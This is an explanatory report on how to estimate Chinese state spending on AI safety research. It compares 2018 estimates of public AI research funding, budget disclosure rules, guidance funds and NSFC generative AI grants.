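# How much does the Chinese state spend on AI safety research? Estimates, missing budgets and comparisons with the US, UK and EU

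## What counts as Chinese public funding for AI safety, and how the money flows

China's central and local governments fund artificial intelligence (AI) safety research through grants, large applied research programmes and the regular budgets of universities and state institutes. The research ranges from keeping advanced models under human control to protecting training data from theft. No Chinese government body publishes a figure for total spending on this research.

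Chinese state spending on AI safety is hard to total, mostly because budgets sort money by the department that receives it and by broad function, such as basic research, with no separate line for a topic this small. AI safety appears, if at all, only further down the chain, in a project title or a laboratory's name. By then the money may have passed through a ministry, a university and a city government, each of which publishes different information. Secrecy also explains some of the gaps. Anyone who wants a total has to estimate it themselves, and the result depends heavily on how they define "public", "safety" and "funding".

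### Public, safety, funding

Public funding is money from central or local government budgets. It includes core funding, which a state institute or university regularly receives as an institution rather than for a named project. It excludes spending by companies, even state-owned ones. *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction. The paper, written at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research centre that advises the US government, divides Chinese research money into central government, local government and enterprises, and counts state-owned firms as enterprises. It does so because outsiders can rarely tell when a ministry has pressed a state-owned firm to pay for a project, or how much of that spending to count as the government's. Any share would have to be justified separately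 for each firm, and probably for each expenditure.

The rule matters because much Chinese AI money has ties to the state but doesn't come from its budget. China Banking News, in *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025), separates four sources: corporate investment, fiscal spending, lending by the state-dominated banks, and equity markets together with state-backed venture funds. Only the fiscal spending is public funding in the strict sense. Borrowers must repay bank loans, and guidance funds, which are state-sponsored venture funds, buy stakes in companies and raise part of their capital from others.

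This report uses two definitions of AI safety research. The narrow one covers only work on general-purpose AI that addresses alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend), control (limiting the damage if it does not), dangerous capabilities, robustness or interpretability (working out what goes on inside the model). It includes, for example, a study of whether a language model would help someone make a nerve agent. The broad definition adds data security, content security, the cybersecurity of AI systems and trustworthy AI in general, so it also includes a study of how to stop a customer-service chatbot from leaking personal records.

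The two scopes are hard to separate in Chinese because one word, *anquan* (安全), means both safety and security. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, had to translate it in the title of a 2025 study from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank. He used both words, separated by a slash, in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. "Safety" would suggest work on models that misbehave, and "security" work on attackers and leaks. The contents don't settle which is meant, because the study covers the vulnerabilities of language models, black-market hacking tools and floods of low-quality generated content, but also "value alignment lapses", which belong to the narrow scope. If a research grant had the same title, an estimator who saw only the title could not tell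 which scope the money belonged to.

A safety project's scope can also change while its name stays the same. CAICT's safety benchmark of April 2024 included tests for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but the May 2025 update, according to ChinAI, gave results only for hallucination (how often models make things up). The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a long safety report from a major state-affiliated think tank that discusses losing control of very advanced AI but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority, on the grounds that it is unlikely in the near term. A research budget that followed this ranking would fund mostly broad-scope work, along with some narrow-scope work that had no separate cost estimate.

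Finally, "funding" can mean money that has been announced, budgeted, awarded or paid out. Colvin and colleagues distinguish similar stages under slightly different names, and funding through the channels they examined for 2018 was at different stages.

| Stage | What has happened | Closest term in Colvin and colleagues | Where they placed Chinese channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | A government has named a sum for a programme that does not exist yet, or a ceiling for its whole lifetime | Aspirational | Guidance funds (at best budgeted) |
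| Budgeted | An established programme has an official figure for the coming period | Budgeted | AI megaproject |
| Awarded | Named recipients have won the money and work is probably under way | Estimated | Key Programs |
| Spent | The money has gone out and the amount is a matter of record | Actual | NSFC grants |

Comparing different kinds of funding figures produces large errors. The city of Tianjin announced a $15 billion fund for the AI industry, and American commentators compared it with what the US government had spent on AI research. Colvin and colleagues object that the Tianjin figure did not appear to be annual, limited to research, funded by the central government, or actually spent.

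Even the official total for all science depends on whether it measures budgeted or actual spending. In March 2026 Finance Minister Lan Fo'an put the year's science and technology spending at nearly 1.3 trillion yuan, up 7.1 percent, according to CGTN's *Finance minister* (2026). That growth rate implies about 1.21 trillion yuan for 2025, but the 2025 budget was 1.24 trillion, according to China Banking News. Most likely, the minister compared the new budget with actual 2025 spending, and governments had spent slightly less than planned. If so, the choice between budgeted and actual spending changes the 2025 figure by more than 20 billion yuan.

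### From the finance ministry to the researcher

Each March the finance ministry presents the central and local budgets to the National People's Congress, the national legislature. It presented the latest budgets in the *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) on 5 March 2026. The Congress's Budget Law, *中华人民共和国预算法* (2018), requires all government income and spending to go into a budget, and it creates central, provincial, city, county and township budgets. How far an outsider can trace the money beyond these budgets depends on the route it takes.

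Funding is easiest to trace through the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the central agency that funds mainly basic research. The finance ministry funds the NSFC, with few other contributors, and the NSFC awards grants to scientists at universities and state institutes. Every December the agency publishes a guide to its programmes. It also publishes an annual report with totals by programme and department, and an online database that lists each award's title, recipient, direct funding and topic code. When Colvin and colleagues copied the database for 2018, they recovered 222 of the 231 AI projects that the annual report counted in the NSFC's largest programme. The 2019 guide, however, mistakenly listed those 231 projects under systems science.

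A project's title and code give little evidence of whether it is about safety or security. The abstracts would help, but Colvin and colleagues found them only in Dimensions, a subscription database they could not access. An estimator also can't read everything by hand, since China's basic research funder was set to back nearly 70,000 projects in a single year (Yicai Global, *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects*, 2026).

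The amount beside each title is also less than the full cost of the research, because it covers only direct funding. The NSFC publishes indirect costs, the overhead that goes to the host institution, only by programme, not for each grant. An NSFC grant cannot pay any of the lead scientist's salary, while a US National Science Foundation grant can cover up to two months of it. The university has to pay that salary from other sources, usually its core funding.

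The National Key Research and Development Programs, or Key Programs, pay for targeted applied research. In 2018 the science ministry ran them, sometimes with other sponsors such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences or a local government. The money goes from the finance ministry to the science ministry and its partners, and then to a university, institute or company. A public annual guide for each programme describes the research tasks and the indicators officials will use to judge them, often in enough detail to classify the topic. A later public notice names the winners and the size of each award. For 2018, Colvin and colleagues found guides for 64 of the 65 programmes begun between 2015 and 2018, and award notices for 62.

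It is much less clear who paid, because the guides are inconsistent about sponsors and the award notices do not mention them. The notices also leave out the winning proposals and any matching funds that recipients had to add. Losing applicants have a short period to object to an award. Colvin and colleagues could not establish whether objections had ever changed the amounts, so they did not call this money spent.

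The Chinese state publishes the research goals of its AI megaproject, the central programme for breakthroughs in "new-generation" AI, but not the budget for each task. The science ministry's 2018 guide describes 16 research tasks in a few sentences each and gives a single budget for all of them. The award notice names the winning teams, nearly all led by universities or government institutes, but gives no amounts. Colvin and colleagues had to assume that the ministry would divide the money evenly among the tasks, though they say they had no reason to expect that it would. They also assumed that the budget covered the projects' whole duration rather than a single year.

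The finance ministry allocates core funding to a body such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the education ministry, which passes it on to institutes and universities for salaries, buildings and equipment. This money is awarded without competition and isn't tied to titled projects. Much safety research must depend on it, since the Academy's Institute of Automation, Peking University and Tsinghua University are all public institutions and, according to AI Safety in China, founding members of the country's AI safety association.

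Two institutions outside AI safety show what such bodies publish. In August 2026, the Central University of Finance and Economics (2026) released its final accounts for 2025 in four tables covering its overall balance, income, spending, and spending from government appropriations. The Academy's Institute of Modern Physics published a longer set for its 2021 budget, with separate tables for basic spending and for official travel, vehicles and hospitality. Neither set lists a table for research topics, and such accounts would include a safety researcher's pay in the total for wages.

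Another central channel, the Bases and Talents Program, sets up research centres and attracts scientists and engineers to work in China. Colvin and colleagues left it out of their study because its data were too scattered.

On the local route, money goes from a city or provincial finance bureau, often through a science and technology bureau, to a project or laboratory. The science and technology bureau of Jingdezhen, a city in Jiangxi province, runs the city's research plans and major projects and draws up the plans for its key laboratories. Its 2025 budget has eleven tables, and the last lists performance targets for individual projects. Shanghai's 2026 format also has eleven tables, including one for project spending from government appropriations. The financial commission office of the city's Party committee used this format for its budget, *上海市2026年市级单位预算* (2026). Local budgets can therefore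 make it easier to trace money to a named project than a university's accounts do. However, they are hard to survey because thousands of departments at four levels of government each publish their own. Adding them up also risks double counting, because some local spending is money transferred from the central government.

### What departments must publish, and what they may withhold

Chinese budgets used to be confidential. Before 2005, delegates to the National People's Congress had to hand back the draft budget at the end of the session, according to Li Xiaohui's article *构建公开透明的预算制度* ("Building an open and transparent budget system"). The finance ministry first published central budget tables promptly in March 2009, and after 2010 nearly all of 98 central departments published their own. The Budget Law did not mention publication until legislators revised it in 2014 to make it a duty.

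Article 14 of the law now governs publication and exempts state secrets. The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the details in *中华人民共和国预算法实施条例* (2020), the law's implementing regulations. Departments must publish their basic spending, which keeps the organisation running, and their project spending, which pays for specific tasks. They must break both down by function to the "item" level. The regulations' definition of a department includes Party organisations, public institutions and the armed forces, though the exemption for state secrets presumably covers most of the armed forces' research spending.

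Chinese budget lines have four levels, which Lu Xin sets out in *我国政府预算公开的现状及建议* as class, section, item and sub-item. In 2013, when central departments' tables already reached items, Lu, a delegate to the National People's Congress, complained that the published budgets were still too general for readers to see where the money had gone. For example, the class "science and technology" contains the section "basic research", which contains the item "natural science foundation". That one item covers all of the NSFC's subjects, so a department can follow the rules fully without publishing anything that bears on AI safety.

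Local rules follow the same pattern. A notice from the finance ministry's general office, *关于印发财政预决算领域基层政务公开标准指引的通知* (2019), makes finance bureaus responsible for publishing the government's overall budget and each department responsible for publishing its own. In Zhuanghe, a small city in the northeast, the big data centre's 2025 budget opens with a rule that departments must publish their budgets within 20 days of the finance bureau's approval. The 2026 budget of Zhuanghe's office services centre includes a similar rule. Both rules make disclosure the default and allow only state secrets to be withheld.

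As written, the exemption is limited. It is hard to tell how much AI safety spending it hides, because the published tables look the same whether spending was left out as secret or never existed. Research programmes do have such gaps. Three of the 16 megaprojects in the state's science plan for 2006 to 2020 were military, and Colvin and colleagues report that no public information exists on them. Work on military uses of AI, or on defending AI against foreign attack, could well be missing from the public record too, and some of it would count as safety research under the broad scope.

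A newer finance ministry rule requires central departments to publish performance targets, which state what a project should achieve. According to GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Finance* (2026), departments published 10 such targets in 2017 and 809 in 2025, and in 2026 they should "in principle" publish them for at least 60 percent of their main projects. This is probably the most useful change in years for anyone estimating spending, because a target may name a topic that the budget table does not. Departments can still withhold targets for up to 40 percent of their main projects without claiming that the projects are secret.

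### Four ways to build an estimate

A top-down estimate takes the fraction of a well-documented programme that goes to AI or AI safety and applies it to a budget total, assuming that the fraction holds elsewhere. This tends to miss how much programmes differ. Colvin and colleagues also warn that the method is biased, because analysts begin with the programmes where they already know AI research exists.

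Adding up published awards is safer. It gives a documented floor, in which every yuan traces back to a published amount, but it tends to miss core funding and projects whose labels do not reveal their subject. The amount missed because of labels can be large even where a government labels its own research. For fiscal year 2020, US agencies reported $654.4 million of projects in their AI category and another $319.1 million of AI-focused money under other headings, so counting only the AI category would have missed about a third of the total.

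When there are no awards to add up, as with a laboratory that runs on core funding, one can estimate spending by counting the laboratory's safety researchers and computing and working out the cost of both. This method tends to miss who paid, since a state laboratory may also have income from companies, and how much of their time the researchers spend on safety.

The remaining method estimates funding from research output, usually published papers. It tends to miss work that never becomes a paper, such as testing for a regulator, and it needs a cost per paper that nobody has measured. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) objects that recent counts of Chinese safety papers measure published research, not funding.

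## Two estimates of all Chinese public AI research spending in 2018

Two groups of American researchers have estimated how much China's governments spent on all AI research in 2018. Neither looked at safety separately, but a top-down estimate of safety spending has to start from a total like theirs, and any errors in that total carry over.

Much higher figures were already circulating. In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, put total Chinese spending on AI systems at $12 billion for 2017 and expected at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not specify whether this was public money or research spending, and her method is not public, but commentators compared the $70 billion with the Pentagon's research budget. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), a memo from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tested such claims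 against Chinese budget data.

### From budget totals to an AI total

Acharya and Arnold started from the finance ministry's 2018 figures for central and local governments combined. The ministry reported 832.7 billion yuan for science and technology, or $120.7 billion at their rate of 6.9 yuan to the dollar. They kept the three lines that correspond to research and development: 64.9 billion yuan for basic research, 175.7 billion for applied research, and 196.0 billion for "technical research and development". They read that last line as experimental development, meaning work that turns existing knowledge into new products and processes. They left out administration, social science, popular science and a few other lines.

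None of the three lines mentions AI. To work out its share, they used the NSFC as a sample of basic research and the Key Programs as a sample of applied research and experimental development. Military research needed a term of its own. Written out, the method is:

AI research spending = (B × b) + (D × d) + (U × 0.6 × m)

B is basic research, D is applied research plus experimental development, and U is the science spending that the ministry includes in its total but does not assign to any line. b, d and m are the AI shares of basic, applied and military research. The 0.6 is the share of military science spending that goes to research proper.

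They estimated in two ways that AI received 1 to 3 percent of NSFC funding. First, they searched Dimensions, a subscription database of grants, for titles and abstracts with terms such as "deep learning", "support vector machine" or "random forest". They found 1,268 grants worth $118 million, or 3.1 percent of the NSFC money in the database. Second, they used the agency's own figures for its largest programme, which put 139 million yuan out of 11.15 billion under AI, or 1.2 percent. Adding the 219 million yuan under automation raises the share to 3.2 percent.

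The keyword search probably gives too high an estimate. It can count a study that merely uses random forests, an ordinary statistical tool, to analyse its data. When Acharya and Arnold checked the largest grants by hand, several seemed to have little to do with AI.

The Key Programs were harder to estimate. The two researchers collected 40 calls for proposals from October 2018 to August 2019, worth 13.6 billion yuan and divided into 594 sub-projects. Under a strict rule, they counted only sub-projects whose own descriptions mentioned AI, intelligent systems or a specific AI method, which gave 22. Under a generous rule, they also accepted words like "smart", "robot" or "autonomous", even if these appeared only in the description of the whole programme, which gave 85. The calls give no budget for each sub-project, so the researchers divided each programme's money evenly among its sub-projects.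 This put AI's share of the money at 3 percent under the strict rule and 13 percent under the generous one. They then lowered the upper figure to 10 percent, because much of that money would go to robot hardware and "smart" infrastructure involving little AI research.

China does not publish its military research budget, so Acharya and Arnold estimated it from a gap in the civilian one. Of the 832.7 billion yuan, the ministry assigned 523.9 billion to specific lines and left 308.8 billion unexplained. Yutao Sun and Cong Cao had attributed a similar gap in the central government's 2011 accounts to the defence agencies and estimated that a little under 60 percent of it was research. Acharya and Arnold made both assumptions about the 308.8 billion. They put the AI share of that research at 1 to 10 percent, because they had no evidence that the military gives AI much more or much less of its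 research money than civilian agencies do.

| Type of research | Total spending (billion yuan) | AI share | AI spending (billion yuan) | In dollars | Certainty, in the researchers' own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 | $90–290 million | Low to moderate |
| Applied and experimental development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 | $1.6–5.4 billion | Low |
| Military | Up to 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 | $0.3–2.7 billion | Very low |
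| All | | | 13.5–57.5 | $2.0–8.4 billion | Very low |

Acharya and Arnold intend these figures only as an order-of-magnitude estimate of a few billion dollars, and at most something closer to $10 billion. They are more confident that China was not spending tens of billions a year on AI research. Its reported public research spending totaled about $63 billion in 2018, so spending that much on AI would have meant that China was either neglecting every other strategic technology or massively underreporting its research spending. Neither seemed likely to them. This is a good argument against the $70 billion figure.

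The estimate is much weaker as a measurement. In the table, applied research and experimental development make up about four fifths of the total at the low end and nearly two thirds at the high end, so the result depends mostly on the AI share of the Key Programs, which varies by a factor of more than three. The choice of official statistics matters far less, since the finance ministry's research total for 2017 was only about 13 percent above that of the National Bureau of Statistics.

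Both ends of the range in the military row assume that all the unexplained money was military, which Acharya and Arnold themselves consider highly unlikely, so the low end of $2.0 billion isn't really a minimum. The CSET memo also extends Sun and Cao's reasoning, which covered only central spending, to local governments. An endnote divides the unexplained money into 88 billion yuan of central spending and 300 billion of local spending, but these add up to 388 billion, not the stated total of 308.8 billion. Without the military row, the civilian estimate is 11.7 to 39 billion yuan, or $1.7 to 5.7 billion.

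The researchers checked their estimates against other data. About 3.2 percent of all Chinese academic articles from 2018 used their AI keywords in the title or abstract, close to their upper figure for basic research. Fewer than 10 percent of 230 state key laboratories had AI-related words in their names or descriptions. Both results support "a few percent" as a rough guide, but they don't help much with applied research, where most of the money is.

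### The recount

Thomas Colvin of the Science and Technology Policy Institute had commented on a draft of the CSET memo. In February 2020, Colvin and colleagues published a narrower study of how much Chinese spending could fairly be compared with US federal spending on civilian AI research.

The team counted money only if it came from the central government, was mainly for AI, went to research and development, and was "viable", meaning that the government was likely to hand it over. It graded viability on the scale from aspirational to actual.

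They applied the tests by asking eight questions about each funding route. What data exist, and how detailed are they? Who provides the money, who ends up with it, and how does it get from one to the other? What period does it cover? Does it also pay for things other than research, or for subjects other than AI? Is there evidence that the route works differently in practice from the official description? An answer often helps with more than one test. Knowing the recipient, for example, helps to judge the purpose, because a university will probably spend a grant on research, whereas a company might use it to finish a product it already sells.

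Only the NSFC passed all four tests. The Key Programs fell short on the test for central government money because local governments and others sometimes act as sponsors. The AI megaproject fell short on viability because the ministry had published a budget but no award amounts. Guidance funds failed on subject, purpose and viability, and only partly met the test for central government money.

For the subject test, the team used a classification from the US federal budget for networking and information technology research, which sorts projects into 11 categories. A project counts as AI only if no other category fits it better. A robot that uses machine vision goes under robotics. Research on how people and machines interact also goes in another category, even if it involves some language processing, as does a data management tool that uses some machine learning. The rule is strict, but American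 officials apply it to American projects, so a fair comparison requires applying it to Chinese projects too.

Under the rule's official clarifications, research on security problems peculiar to AI counts as AI research, including work on the exploitation of "flaws in an AI system's goals". Research on protecting privacy, securing information systems in general, or using AI to improve cybersecurity belongs to a separate category for cybersecurity and privacy. Colvin and colleagues' AI total would therefore include most narrow-scope safety research but omit much of the broad-scope research.

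For the NSFC, the team used the agency's topic codes. Five matched the American category: foundations of AI, machine learning, machine perception and pattern recognition, natural language processing, and knowledge representation. Research under these codes received 210 million yuan ($32 million) from seven programmes that made up about 70 percent of the NSFC's direct research funding. About 90 million yuan of that went to machine perception and pattern recognition. The resulting AI share, about 1 percent, agrees with the lower of the two CSET shares.

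The team judged that 10 of the AI megaproject's 16 research tasks were about AI in the American sense. The other six dealt with robotics, sensing devices or cooperation between people and machines. Splitting the 870 million yuan budget evenly across all 16 tasks gives the 10 AI tasks about 540 million yuan, or $82 million.

The table below shows their results, in millions of dollars, alongside those of CSET and Development Solutions Europe, a firm that made rough estimates to show European researchers where they could apply for Chinese money. The second number in a cell is the size of the pool that the group examined.

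| Funding route | Comparable with US spending? | Colvin and colleagues | Acharya and Arnold | Development Solutions Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFC | Yes | 32 of 3,250 (1.0%) | 18–54 of 1,663 (1.1–3.2%) | 106 |
| Key Programs | Partially | 24 of 3,325 (0.7%) | 62–267 of 2,056 (3.0–13%) | No figure |
| AI megaproject | Partially | 82 of 131 | 131 of 131 | 131 of 131 |
| Total | | 138 | 211–452 | 237 |

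Colvin and colleagues calculated the $211–452 million in the CSET column themselves. Acharya and Arnold did not offer it as an estimate or use the megaproject to calculate their shares.

The $138 million covers only the AI money that the recount could find in three funding routes, so it isn't a total for China either. It leaves out AI work inside projects that are mainly about something else. It is also uncertain, because nearly 60 percent of it comes from the megaproject and depends on the assumed even split. Only the $32 million from the NSFC is a record of money awarded and spent. Even that can't be compared directly with grants from the US National Science Foundation, because the two agencies have different rules on researchers' salaries.

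The sums also cover several years of spending. NSFC awards last one to four years and Key Programs projects one to five, and Colvin and colleagues assumed that a published Key Programs amount covers a project's whole life. Money "from 2018" is therefore money the government committed in that year's round. If each round were about the same size, a year's commitments would roughly equal its spending, because earlier rounds would still be paying out. In a quickly growing field, the government commits more in a year than it spends.

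### Why the Key Programs figures differ so much

Both groups looked at the Key Programs. Colvin and colleagues found $24 million for AI, while the other group found $62 million to $267 million, even though Colvin and colleagues had examined about 60 percent more money.

They attribute the difference mainly to classification. They too began with a keyword search, which turned up 61 projects in 22 programmes, but then they read the descriptions and found that many projects that used words like "artificial intelligence" had little or nothing to do with it. Only 11, worth 162 million yuan, were mainly about AI. Another 33, worth 610 million yuan, fitted other American categories such as data management, networking or health technology.

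Adding those 33 projects back raises the AI share of the Key Programs from 0.7 percent to 3.5 percent, slightly above the strict CSET figure of 3 percent. At the lower end, then, the two estimates differ mainly because one counts projects that involve some AI in full and the other leaves them out. Neither method is right, because such projects spend only part of their money on AI, and the public documents don't show how much.

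The upper CSET figure includes whole programmes on subjects like intelligent robots, smart cities and transport, which would mostly fall under other categories in the American classification. Acharya and Arnold knew that this counted too much, so they cut 13 percent to 10.

The groups also looked at different calls. Colvin and colleagues used the 2018 round, for which the ministry issued some calls as early as October 2017. The CSET sample runs from October 2018 to August 2019 and includes calls for the 2019 round. Acharya and Arnold acknowledge that a full search for 2018 would have needed to start in the summer of 2017. Some of the gap could therefore reflect a real change in spending from one year to the next, but spending is unlikely to have changed tenfold.

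### The other 90 percent

The NSFC and the Key Programs together accounted for about 10 percent of the roughly $60 billion that Chinese central and local governments spent on civilian research in 2018. Acharya and Arnold applied the AI shares they had found in those programs to the rest of the spending. Colvin and colleagues declined to extrapolate this way and concluded that nobody could credibly estimate total public spending on AI research from public data.

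The 10 percent comes from programmes in which researchers compete publicly for grants, so it is some of the most transparent funding in the system. Even there, the team couldn't always tell who had paid or how much each project received, and they saw little chance of examining the remaining 90 percent in the same detail. The sample is also biased towards programmes that support AI.

Both of the CSET proxies are central programmes, but the finance ministry's totals also include local governments. It is unknown whether provinces and cities give AI the same share of their research budgets. Local governments may spend more on AI research than the central government does, because Beijing leaves them to carry out much of its technology policy and officials' promotions depend on the results.

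Acharya and Arnold could answer that a crude estimate is better than none, especially when the alternative in public debate was $70 billion. They call their assumption crude, and they defend using the Key Programs data only because it is more detailed, and probably more reliable, than the data on other applied research. That is reasonable for estimating an order of magnitude, but not for producing a number to use in further multiplication.

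Using Colvin and colleagues' shares of 1.0 and 0.7 percent in the CSET formula, and leaving out military research, gives public AI research spending of about 3.3 billion yuan, or $470 million, in 2018. The CSET memo's civilian range was $1.7 to 5.7 billion. Both calculations use the same finance ministry totals, but their results differ by a factor of up to twelve because the shares depend on how one reads project descriptions in a programme that makes up a small part of the spending. Colvin and colleagues did not do this calculation, and their argument against extrapolation applies equally to the low and high estimates.

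### How guidance funds inflate the total

The largest figures people quote for Chinese AI spending come from guidance funds. A government announces a fund's target size before the managers have raised the other investors' share. The government gives up part of its profit to attract those investors. By the end of 2018 China had more than a thousand such funds. Acharya and Arnold put their commitments at about $584 billion and their targets at more than $1.7 trillion.

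The $15 billion (100 billion yuan) that Tianjin announced for a fund in May 2018 was a target of this kind, and the money may not have been mainly for AI. Colvin and colleagues found that the fund appeared to focus mostly on robotics, and that it reserved 30 percent of its capital for smart manufacturing and for helping traditional industries adopt it. A few months later, Shanghai announced a fund of the same size, which began operating in August 2019 with a tenth of the money.

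Acharya and Arnold estimated how much AI investment such targets produced in 2018. They listed 48 funds plausibly related to AI, with combined targets of $628 billion. Guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of what they had announced, which reduces the total for the 48 funds to $209 billion. If they invested a fifth of that each year, an unusually fast pace, they would have put about $40 billion into companies in 2018. If 5 to 20 percent of that went to AI, the total would be $2 to 8 billion. The first two reductions alone would turn Tianjin's $15 billion into about $1 billion a year.

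Even the remaining amount isn't a measure of research spending, because a company that sells a stake to a fund can spend the money on marketing, rent or cleaning as well as research. Colvin and colleagues reached a similar upper limit by starting from all venture investment in Chinese AI companies, which came to about $6 billion in 2018. The guidance funds' share could not have exceeded that.

Some funds invest little of their money. One government fund of 72 billion yuan had invested about a tenth of its capital as planned, and at the end of 2017 it held 88.7 percent of its money in wealth management products. Auditors questioned in 2018 why two national funds, one for emerging industries and one for advanced manufacturing, had both put billions into the same electric car maker.

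The national AI fund of 2025 has 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), and a state-backed company manages it under the guidance of the industry and finance ministries. Cao reports in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* that part of the money comes from the third phase of the "Big Fund", the state's investment fund for computer chips, which has a registered capital of 344 billion yuan. Adding the two funds together would therefore also overcount spending, because some of the money would be included twice. The AI fund buys equity along the whole supply chain, including computing power, data and applications, and the official in charge singled out robots and other machines that act in the physical world. A software company that tests models for dangerous behaviour might qualify, but the fund's stated aims don't set aside money for one.

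A larger fund followed in March 2025, with a target of one trillion yuan. China Banking News reports that officials said the fund would draw this money from regional governments and private investors, so most of it would not come from the central budget. Spread evenly over the fund's planned 20 years, the target comes to 50 billion yuan a year for AI, quantum science, future energy and other fields combined.

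Guidance funds are still important. Beraja, Peng and colleagues traced the investments of 1,863 government venture funds between 2000 and 2023 through layers of intermediate funds to individual companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses their totals, $912 billion for all industries and $184 billion for AI companies, to warn that figures for private investment alone understate how much capital China directs to AI. But the AI figure again depends on labels, because the researchers identified AI companies by keywords in business registrations, according to Stanford SCCEI's summary of the study, *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. The figure therefore includes all the money the funds invested in a company registered as an AI business, whatever the company spent it on.

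Government venture investment began to grow quickly in 2014, the year legislators revised the Budget Law. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026) argue in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* that the revision caused this growth. If they are right, the law that made departments publish their budgets also helped move public money into funds whose investments are much harder to follow.

### Later estimates of the whole

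*Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the threat analysis company Recorded Future, is the most direct successor to the two studies. It estimates with low confidence that China's central government spends "on the order of several billion USD annually" on research likely to be related to AI. This figure is similar to CSET's, but CSET also counted spending by local governments and the military.

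Recorded Future looked at the NSFC's spending on AI and automation, the annual sums proposed for the AI megaproject, and the research budgets of three Chinese Academy of Sciences institutes that concentrate on AI. Including the institutes is an improvement, because it captures part of the core funding that neither earlier group had measured directly. The company also found 2.4 billion yuan ($327 million) for state key laboratories in the budgets of the education ministry and the Academy. About 29 percent of that would go to information and communications technology, again assuming that every laboratory received the same amount. The NSFC series combines AI with automation, and in 2018 their combined share was nearly three times as large as that of AI alone.

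Spending in these channels declined until about 2023. Recorded Future attributes this partly to the pandemic's effect on the economy and warns that other channels are missing. It judges Chinese central spending to be roughly similar to the $2.8 billion the US government budgeted for civilian AI research in fiscal year 2025, and probably somewhat lower. For guidance funds, it averages the $184 billion over 2013 to 2023 to get $16.7 billion a year, but cautions that the broad definition of an AI company may make this too high. This average is at least twice CSET's upper figure for the funds in 2018.

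Other recent totals measure capital spending on AI rather than research. Bank of America forecast that this spending would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan in China in 2025, with governments supplying up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion), Tech Wire Asia reports. That government figure is nearly seven times the top of the CSET range, but most of the total goes to data centres and energy infrastructure, according to KrASIA's *China's AI spending could hit RMB 700 billion*. Safety researchers may eventually use some of the computers in those data centres. Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* mentions a plan, still under discussion in 2026, to invest about 2 trillion yuan in data centres over five years, which would also be capital spending.

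Stanford HAI's policy chapter tracks public spending on AI in the United States and several European countries but has no comparable series for China. It uses contract records for every country it covers, and also grants for the United States.

The CSET estimate of 13.5 to 57.5 billion yuan was 1.6 to 6.9 percent of all public science and technology spending in 2018. Applying the same percentages to the 1.24 trillion yuan budgeted for 2025 gives an updated estimate of about 20 to 86 billion yuan, or very roughly $3 to 12 billion. This assumes that AI's share of the science budget stayed the same for seven years, which seems unlikely because the NSFC's AI grants had already about doubled between 2014 and 2018.

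### Adding a safety share

To get from AI research to AI safety research, each term of the CSET formula needs one more factor, the part of AI research that deals with safety:

Safety research spending = (B × b × s₁) + (D × d × s₂) + (U × 0.6 × m × s₃)

The safety shares of basic, applied and military AI research are s₁, s₂ and s₃, respectively. Neither 2018 study measured them. The following figures are illustrative and are not an estimate of what China spends.

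If safety made up between 0.5 and 5 percent of AI research in every category, public spending on it was between about $10 million and about $420 million. The low figure is 0.5 percent of 13.5 billion yuan, or 68 million yuan, and the high figure is 5 percent of 57.5 billion yuan, or 2.9 billion yuan. They differ by a factor of 43 because the estimates of total AI spending differ by a factor of 4.3 and the assumed safety shares by a factor of 10.

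Multiplying the extremes somewhat exaggerates the likely error, because both inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the two errors are independent and both ranges are equally reliable, the combined error on a logarithmic scale is the square root of the sum of their squares. The spread then falls to a factor of about 15, or roughly $16 million to $250 million, which is still too wide to tell a token effort from a substantial one. This correction also assumes the CSET range is right. With the civilian total of 3.3 billion yuan implied by Colvin and colleagues' shares, the low end drops to about 16 million yuan ($2.4 million), and the highest and lowest answers are nearly 180 times apart.

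A single safety share for all research is also unrealistic. If safety took 5 percent of spending on basic AI research, where academics choose their own topics, and only 0.5 percent of spending on applied AI research, then at the bottom of the CSET range basic research would contribute about 33 million yuan and applied research about 55 million. Applied research would still supply most of the safety money because its budget is so much larger. Even with a perfect measure of safety research in the NSFC, most of the total would depend on the Key Programs share, the number the two groups disagreed about most.

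One also cannot apply a safety share from one study to an AI total from another. The total under the generous CSET rule includes robots and smart infrastructure, so safety research makes up a smaller share of it than of the smaller total under the American classification. Applying a share measured among machine learning grants to the generous total would greatly overstate safety spending.

The formula also leaves money out of the broad-scope estimate. Much research on data security and privacy is classified as cybersecurity and isn't counted in the AI total, so a percentage of that total can't include it. A broad-scope estimate must also add spending on security research outside AI, but the finance ministry's lines for basic and applied research don't show that spending or AI spending separately.

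## NSFC grants for generative AI safety: the most visible money

In December 2023 the NSFC invited applications for a small grant programme on generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. Most of the research described in the Chinese notice, *“生成式人工智能基础研究”专项项目申请指南* ("application guide for special projects on basic research in generative AI"), has little to do with safety. But Sixth Tone, in *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), described the programme as one for "generative AI safety and evaluation". Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, presented it in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) as the NSFC's first call for projects on value alignment.

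The NSFC set out six research directions. Four are how abilities emerge in large models, new network architectures, more efficient training and inference, and models for particular industries. Another is alignment, where the agency wanted techniques that fit large models to human values, withstand attacks and make the models less harmful. The last is automatic evaluation, where researchers would build tests and datasets for six aspects of a model's performance, including harmlessness and the handling of long documents.

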